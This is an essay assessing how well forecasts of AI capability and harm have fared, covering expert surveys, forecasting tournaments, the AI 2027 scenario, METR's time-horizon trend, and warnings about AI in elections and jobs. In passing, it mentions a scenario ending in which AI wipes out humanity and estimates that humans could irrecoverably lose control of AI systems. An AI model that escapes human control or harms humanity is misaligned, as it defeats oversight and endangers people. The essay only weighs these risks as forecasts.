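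Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The second group had first been asked about four particular jobs, including surgeon, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. The gap also appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

The form of the answer mattered too. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought the machines had a 50% chance of existing, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the probability for a fixed year, which implied 34 years. Estimates of tiny probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. When researchers asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction from AI as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, but it was about 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance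 of being struck by lightning.

The labs can therefore look extreme or reasonable depending on the survey question chosen for comparison, and they look extreme when Amodei's date is compared with 2116. Estimates of danger also depend on the question. A study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland found that 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). LEAP's figure for 2030 was 1% even with rapid progress, but LEAP counted only events that kill a tenth of humanity. Comparisons between groups are most reliable when everyone answered the same question in the same survey, as the industry and academic researchers did.

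### Timelines in late 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The forecasts come from LEAP's April and May 2026 survey, which defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the work of every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

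Some well-informed people now expect it much sooner. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. Different definitions can't explain why his forecast is earlier than LEAP's, because matching the best experts is harder than outperforming a 90th-percentile professional.

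The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Even Erdil's median is ten years earlier than the LEAP experts' median for AGI, though those experts answered before AI's autumn successes in mathematics and might now answer differently.

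*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks named forecasters, who mostly moved their AGI dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025. Everyone in it who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it closer. The move to later dates in 2025 shows that people in this circle do not only reinforce one another's alarm. LEAP's outsiders moved in the same direction as its experts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as experts did.

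Support for slowing down may have grown as well. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so comparing them can't show how large any change was.

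### Why a gap would not show who is wrong

Even if a better survey found that frontier lab staff expected AGI ten years sooner than other experts, the cause could be either lab culture or early access to models. Outsiders might be biased too. An academic who has spent a career on a rival approach to AI, for example, has a reason to expect the labs' approach to stall. Agreement between the groups would not prove them right, since both could have copied the same mistake.

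People choose to take surveys, as they choose lab jobs, partly because of what they already believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, most of them early in AI careers, who volunteered to predict the year's progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better than humans by 2030, while the AI Impacts respondents, using nearly the same definition, gave even odds of that by 2047. Three-quarters of the volunteers gave more than a 10% chance that the outcome would be extremely bad. Most of them probably became interested in AI forecasting because they already thought AI would matter soon.

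Grace and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Researchers who had thought a lot about the risk of extinction gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. The first group may have noticed dangers that others had missed, or they may have thought more about the risk because they were already worried.

To find out whether working at a lab changes people's views, a researcher would have to survey the same people before they joined and again a year or two later, along with people who turned down similar offers. LEAP surveys the same panelists repeatedly and could compare their forecasts before and after a job change, but few of its 339 experts are likely to move to a frontier lab.

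## How forecasts of AI capability have scored

In predictions that have since come due, forecasters with no stake in the labs mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Lab leaders tended to name dates that were too early, as critics would expect if lab culture leads people to expect too much too soon. But their errors were small compared with those of people who expected little to happen.

### A tournament that closed a month before ChatGPT

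In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts. Over four months they answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. FRI rewarded accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

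By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
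| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 25% chance often happens, so no single row shows that the experts were wrong, but the four rows together are stronger evidence. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four coming true would have been 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. They weren't independent, so the true odds were less extreme, but both groups clearly expected too little progress.

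The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

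The experts were also much more worried about AI. Their median estimate of the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% among the superforecasters. When FRI compared individuals, it found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their beliefs about any of the long-run risks, so the experts' better results on the AI tests may not make their fears more trustworthy. But the accuracy scores in that comparison cover hydrogen and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they might hide a link between skill at forecasting AI and fear of it. Too few AI questions have resolved for the tournament to show whether that link exists.

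### What people with short timelines predicted for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They were the volunteers with short timelines described earlier, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. If people like this exaggerate, their forecasts for a single year should have been too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median answers with what happened:

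| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
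| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Survey respondents did well on the benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. They overestimated progress on one of the five, clearly underestimated it on two and were nearly exact on the others. Their FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%, which made the question much easier for anyone who answered afterwards.

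The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because it started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple within the year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of weapons risks, including biological ones, from medium to high, which it did.

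The forecasters overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of about three. This is the kind of mistake the critics describe, in which people absorbed in AI assume that everyone else will soon worry about it too.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year about as accurately as those who expected them later. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates had influenced many people's timelines, finished third. Cotra reported in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence having been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too cautious about revenue.

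### Benjamin Todd's score for 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 comparison is broader, and many of its forecasts come from FRI's LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most predictions. Models reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again above the average, but the best model had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

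The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem of that kind by December 2027 at 7%.

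Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed it would fall about halfway back to the old rate, but it didn't. Todd also thought in percentage points when scores were growing exponentially. Going from 2% to 4% on a hard test takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 2% is four doublings away from 32%. A low score can therefore make a test look far beyond AI a year or two before AI does well on it.

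Todd found that company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, "and only a little". Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months would take six to 18 months.

The rule is a rough summary made after the event, and it leaves unclear how to treat longer forecasts. In January 2025, for example, Amodei forecast that AI would be better than almost everyone by 2026 or 2027. If leaders are typically late by up to a year, that AI should arrive by the end of 2028. If the wait can be three times as long as they forecast, it could take until the end of 2033. The difference matters a great deal to a government working out how long it has to prepare, and forecasts about the next six months can't show which reading is right.

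A threefold delay is large by some standards, as when a house promised in six months takes 18, but it is minor compared with an error of 28 years. Someone who had tripled the wait that every lab leader predicted would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who had trusted the median AI researcher's forecast on mathematics.

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast by people with short timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

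At that speed, ten months of the story take a little over 15 months in reality. Events the scenario places in 2027 would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and its authors expected further delay because growth in computing power and staff would probably slow.

The 65% is an average of very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI can handle grew either at the predicted pace or at 66% of it, depending on which prediction is used, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally would have given an average of 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so its authors averaged by category instead, which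 lowered the result to 65%.

In July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%, and by August they put it at 70% to 90%. By then they had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slow, which may explain part of the increase. But they had also removed predictions about computing power, most of which had held up, so it is hard to tell how much the changes raised the estimate.

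The scenario's boldest and most important claim is that, after 2026, AI will start to improve itself so fast that superintelligence follows within about a year. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends, so that claim would remain untested even if they all proved correct.

The authors' own dates have moved in both directions:

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| During 2025 | Dates moved later |
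| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 |

An automated coder is AI so useful that a lab would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding than the team had expected. A superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, is AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers and outdo the best of them. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given such a researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

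The November change came mostly from one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up had been under 4% in even their most aggressive model.

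If METR is right, the people most often accused of exaggerating had been too cautious in this case, but METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the low end would put AI's contribution far below the estimate that the new dates rest on. Outsiders also can't judge most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR's researchers saw that evidence and say much of it has more than one plausible interpretation.

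The title "AI 2027" also suggests more confidence than its authors had. They considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, which is different from a median. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come later because most of the remaining probability falls in the 2030s. Lifland's median for AI that could code as well as the best humans was 2030. A reader who took the title to mean that AI would probably reach that level by 2027 got a stronger warning than the authors would have given if asked for a median.

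### Dates that lab leaders gave

Some of the most quoted forecasts from lab leaders have failed. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a record of prominent predictions by the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, marks this as missed. It gives the same grade to Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and to a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

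Amodei's forecast deserves credit for giving a near date and a number, but it didn't specify whose code it covered. If he meant all code written anywhere, it was badly wrong. A forecast about Anthropic's own programmers, who have the newest models and strong reasons to use them, would have been much easier to meet. Listeners outside the industry probably thought he meant all code, and a forecaster who wants to be understood should expect that.

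Altman had said only that the first agents *may* join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce, which makes the claim hard to prove wrong. Coding agents earned substantial revenue that year. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo cite as support for a similar prediction of their own. Agents that book trips and order food struggled to find users. Whether this counts as joining the workforce depends on what the scorer thinks an agent must be able to do.

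Differing definitions can make forecasts hard to compare even when they come from the same person. Readers of the online article *The case for AGI by 2030* argued over whether two of Amodei's forecasts contradicted each other. One was about AI that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and the other was about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". These are very different levels of capability, so he could have sincerely given a different date for each. One commenter accepted this but still thought Amodei had probably been too optimistic over the years.

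Insiders below the top ranks have a more mixed record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would become less important.

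Critics have a fair case against the lab leaders on dates, but it is weaker than a list of failed forecasts suggests, because Amodei's most important capability forecast, made in January 2025, runs until the end of 2027.

### METR's trend in November 2026

METR's "time horizon" is now the most closely watched measure of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon can do about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, usually in far less time.

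Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the horizon in hours after another *t* months would be

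$$27 \times 2^{t/3.6}$$

which grows about tenfold a year and gives some 270 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the same growth would take more than a year and a half.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But people differ widely in how fast they work, and if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow as a group, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

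Forecasters can be misled by this noise. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with most of the probability between 15 and 40 hours. Weeks later METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the January forecast had been much too conservative. In November the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the January forecast looks much better than Cotra thought in March. The more cautious forecasts have done worse. Most LEAP panelists expected the horizon at the stricter standard of 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

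### Benchmarks and useful work

Nearly all these results come from tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the tasks that labs find easiest to train AI on. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times and learn from each success. There is no similar way to practise choosing a good research question, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

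METR's November update included some messier tasks, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the best-known charts are wrong about real work. Using data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI, he compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with the length that forecasts imply for similar models. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, the ratios are 111 and 114. The task length measured at OpenAI also grew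 much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

This is the best evidence that forecasts of AI's abilities can overestimate the pace of progress even when benchmark scores are higher than expected, but it has weaknesses. Naam's METR figures are extrapolated from a composite index of benchmark scores, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements. Staff may also give AI tasks that nobody could complete. Anthropic, where METR found the large speed-up, hasn't published comparable data, so Naam's figures can't show whether Anthropic's models do better.

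Revenue suggests that AI is useful for more than scoring well on tests. Companies pay $100 billion a year for it, and even forecasters who were optimistic about benchmarks underestimated sales. At the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, while most forecasters had expected 4%. But customers may be paying for what they hope AI will do, and employment and national output have barely changed. AI has become useful faster than most people predicted, but it is still much less reliable at office work than its benchmark scores suggest.

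### Who picks the questions and marks the answers

A scorer can make forecasters look good or bad by choosing which predictions to count. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so anyone browsing it would conclude that people who forecast rapid AI progress are always wrong. The AI Forecast Ledger includes successes, but it covers the most prominent predictions. Only five of its 11 had come due by September 2026, and one of those five, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. Five predictions, one of them about radiologists, are far too few to estimate how often lab leaders are right.

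The archive also contains a probably false quotation from 1970, in which Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicts that a machine will match an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts, found many other errors in the magazine article it came from. Muehlhauser concluded that early AI researchers were too optimistic, but that popular accounts exaggerate how optimistic they were. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50. The common argument that people in AI have always promised AGI within a decade or two relies partly on a few colourful quotations.

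FRI's tournament is the least open to this problem, since its organisers fixed the questions in 2022, when they couldn't know the answers. AI Digest also fixed its survey questions in advance, but it chose them to track the view of the future behind *AI 2027*, and the *AI 2027* team helped write the analysis. Todd picked which forecasts to discuss after the results were in, and had already argued in public that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Progress that beat the forecasts supports that argument, so Todd had little to lose by admitting to past caution in the essay.

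Forecasters who grade themselves are not always generous. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the lower of their possible grades in February and admitted the error in their graph. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. But this 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because the forecasts came without probabilities. It would be excellent if others had thought the events nearly impossible, but very poor if everyone had expected them. The report's forecasts presumably fall somewhere between.

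These choices could change the size of the errors but are unlikely to explain their direction. The tournament, the survey and LEAP used different people and questions, and in each, AI's measured abilities mostly matched or beat the median forecast.

### Why a good record on capability doesn't confirm a harm forecast

People who warned of AI's dangers often expected rapid progress too, and they were right about the progress. How much credit should that earn the warnings? Leaving aside disasters that weaker AI might cause, the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence is a product of two numbers:

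$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{superintelligence}) \times P(\text{catastrophe if superintelligence})$$

Suppose someone in 2024 thought superintelligence had a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it did, for a total risk of 1%. If the results of 2025 and 2026 lead them to raise the first number to 60%, the total becomes 3%, which is a good reason to take the danger more seriously. But a sceptic who put the second number at one in a million can make the same revision and still have a total risk below one in a million. The two agree about the benchmarks, but their risk estimates differ by a factor of 50,000.

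Fast progress can also affect the second number, because it leaves less time to make the technology safe. Lifland and colleagues similarly argue that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher if one arrives in 2027. The benchmark results support the claim about time, but they don't show how hard alignment is or what a misaligned system would do, and most of the disagreement about extinction is over those questions.

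Forecasts of harm also depend on how people behave, which the AI Digest's forecasters predicted poorly. They predicted the score on a mathematics test to within a percentage point but were far off on what customers would spend and what the public would worry about. Predicting whether criminals will adopt a tool, or whether governments will react in time, is more like predicting spending or public worry than predicting a test score. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI wipes out humanity, but its authors have graded only its predictions about events well before that.

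Some good forecasters forecast capability and harm separately. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by then. Cotra expected "nothing too crazy" to happen in 2026 but worried about later years.

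## Warnings of 2023 and 2024 about elections and jobs

Forecasts of harm are easiest to check when they concern things people already count, such as votes and jobs. In 2023 and 2024, many people warned that AI would corrupt elections and put people out of work. Most of the best-known warnings came from outside the AI labs, so San Francisco's culture can't be the main reason some of them were too strong.

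### What people predicted for the 2024 elections

The most quoted election warning came from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Its Global Risks Report of January 2024 ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk over the next two years, when almost three billion people were due to vote. The report said cautiously that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies". The Forum's article about the report, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), went further and predicted that false information would be one of the biggest challenges democracy had ever faced.

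The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts in academia, business, government and civil society, according to IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks*. They rated the severity of each risk. The top risk covered false information of every kind, while harm from AI was a separate category and ranked only 29th over two years and sixth over ten.

Lab leaders were vaguer. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing that AI's ability to persuade people one to one was "a significant area of concern", with an election due the next year. He gave no probability and didn't say how to recognise the harm. Gary Marcus went much further at the same hearing, saying that outsiders would use AI to affect elections and that democracy itself was threatened.

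The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, gave a more measured warning in May 2024. It had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed, and thought the effect on results was limited. It was more worried about polarised debate and about people harassing politicians with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of things that never happened.

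### What researchers found in 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use that Wired had collected from the year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters.

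For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. In a collection of false claims about the US election, crude fakes made without AI, such as slowed-down videos, were seven times as common as AI-made content.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they were partly evaluating their own prediction. They first wrote that most of the uses of AI weren't deceptive, and later corrected this to half.

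Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reached a similar conclusion from far more material. Clegg (2024) reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content on political and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified during 11 major election periods. But Meta runs the platforms and develops AI, so it had reasons to play the problem down. The figure leaves out anything that fact-checkers never examined, including fakes so convincing that nobody questioned them. It also leaves out other platforms, such as X and Telegram, where videos linked to Russia made false claims about the US election.

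The Turing Institute found 16 fakes that had spread widely in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The US campaign had "far higher" but still moderate volumes, according to the institute's November report, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

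Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result. The people who saw them often already agreed with them. Stockwell did find other harms. People made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, which may discourage women from standing for office. Fear of AI also caused harm. One British candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, which led to a rumour that the candidate did not exist. The candidate was real and received online abuse.

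### Why a count of fakes can't measure votes

These researchers could count known fakes and sometimes measure how far they spread, but they couldn't tell how many votes changed. That would have required comparing people who saw a fake with similar people who didn't. If a deepfake reached one voter in ten and persuaded one in 200 of those to switch sides, one voter in 2,000 would switch, moving the winning margin by 0.1 percentage points. No opinion poll could detect so small a change, but it could decide a very close election. In UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024), Stockwell calls for researchers to have better access to social media platforms' data.

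Earlier research on persuasion makes it unlikely that a few dozen deepfakes swung a national election, since even professional campaigns achieve little with far more ads. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the effects on turnout were tiny.

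That research has less bearing on Altman's warning, which was about conversation. A database of deepfakes can't test that warning, because a persuasive conversation leaves no fake for a fact-checker to find. Simon and Altay also describe experiments in which talking to a chatbot changed people's minds about conspiracy theories, vaccines and climate policy. But the experimenters paid people to take part, and in a survey of eight countries only 7% of people used generative AI for political news.

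Precautions against AI fakes may have helped 2024 go better than people had feared, but they can't have prevented much deception if anyone could make similar fakes without AI for a few hundred dollars. In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of leading politicians. After a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary, regulators fined the consultant responsible $6 million, which may have deterred others. The recording had cost $1 and taken 20 minutes to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

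### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns hardly used AI in their advertising in 2024 but spent heavily on it in 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts this spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, citing an article published by the journalism institute Poynter. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, gives the total up to 11 October. By then the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group, had found 220 videos, more than 70% of which did not disclose that they contained AI.

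These sums are what campaigns paid to promote the ads, some of which were harmless and used AI only to replace stock footage of something like a handshake. Other ads showed opponents saying things they had never said. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a monologue on God and gender that the real Talarico had never given. Other Republican ads showed opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times passage in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

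The midterms weaken one of Kapoor and Narayanan's arguments. They argued that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, and that distribution is the harder part. But campaigns with large budgets can pay for distribution, and the 220 videos in the October count cost an average of more than $600,000 each to promote. The argument that campaigns can deceive people just as well without AI still has some force, although an actor would have looked less like Talarico than the AI version did. The total spent on promoting the videos is also small for American politics, at little more than 1% of the $15 billion spent in the 2024 election cycle.

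Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, fears that false ads may influence even voters who know AI made them, and that other voters may stop believing anything. Both effects are plausible, but spending figures can't show whether either occurred.

### Whether the election warning was wrong or early

The two years covered by the World Economic Forum's warning ended in January 2026, ten months before the midterms, so the AI ads can't count as evidence for it. The forum also warned of disrupted elections, and the midterms show only that campaigns now have better tools for misleading people. A prediction that campaigns would routinely use AI to mislead voters by the end of the decade would already look accurate. AI may still disrupt elections. By November 2025 CETaS, the Turing Institute's security centre, was describing attempts to use AI to reduce turnout, and disinformation that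 was harder to debunk than in 2024.

The forum's article was also too strong for the evidence available in January 2024. Political scientists had known for years that mass persuasion is difficult. People had feared a wave of deepfakes before the 2020 US election, but it never came. In 2019 OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model partly because it might generate misinformation, but far more powerful later models did not produce the feared surge in misinformation either. A careful forecaster could have predicted more AI fakes in 2024 but little effect on results, which is roughly what the Turing Institute said that May. The Global Risks Report's "may" is easier to defend than the article's "will", because the tools were new and hardly anyone had tested them in a major election.

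### Estimates of exposure to AI

Predictions about jobs have often failed because AI can take over a task without replacing the person who does it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor in Toronto who also worked for Google, said that people should stop training radiologists and called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. In 2025 US hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology and still had trouble filling vacancies. Hinton said that year that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice in 2016 applied to the whole job, which also includes performing procedures and discussing cases with other doctors. Faster readings may also lead doctors to order more scans.

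The two most quoted estimates of 2023 and 2024 were about tasks too. In March 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. In January 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that almost 40% of jobs worldwide were exposed to AI, and about 60% in advanced economies. Neither estimate included a date by which people would lose those jobs.

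A job is exposed if AI could do some of its tasks or help with them. If five workers could each hand a fifth of their tasks to AI, the exposed work is equivalent to one full-time job. Their employer might dismiss one of them, or keep all five and get more work done. If lower costs bring in more customers, the employer might hire a sixth.

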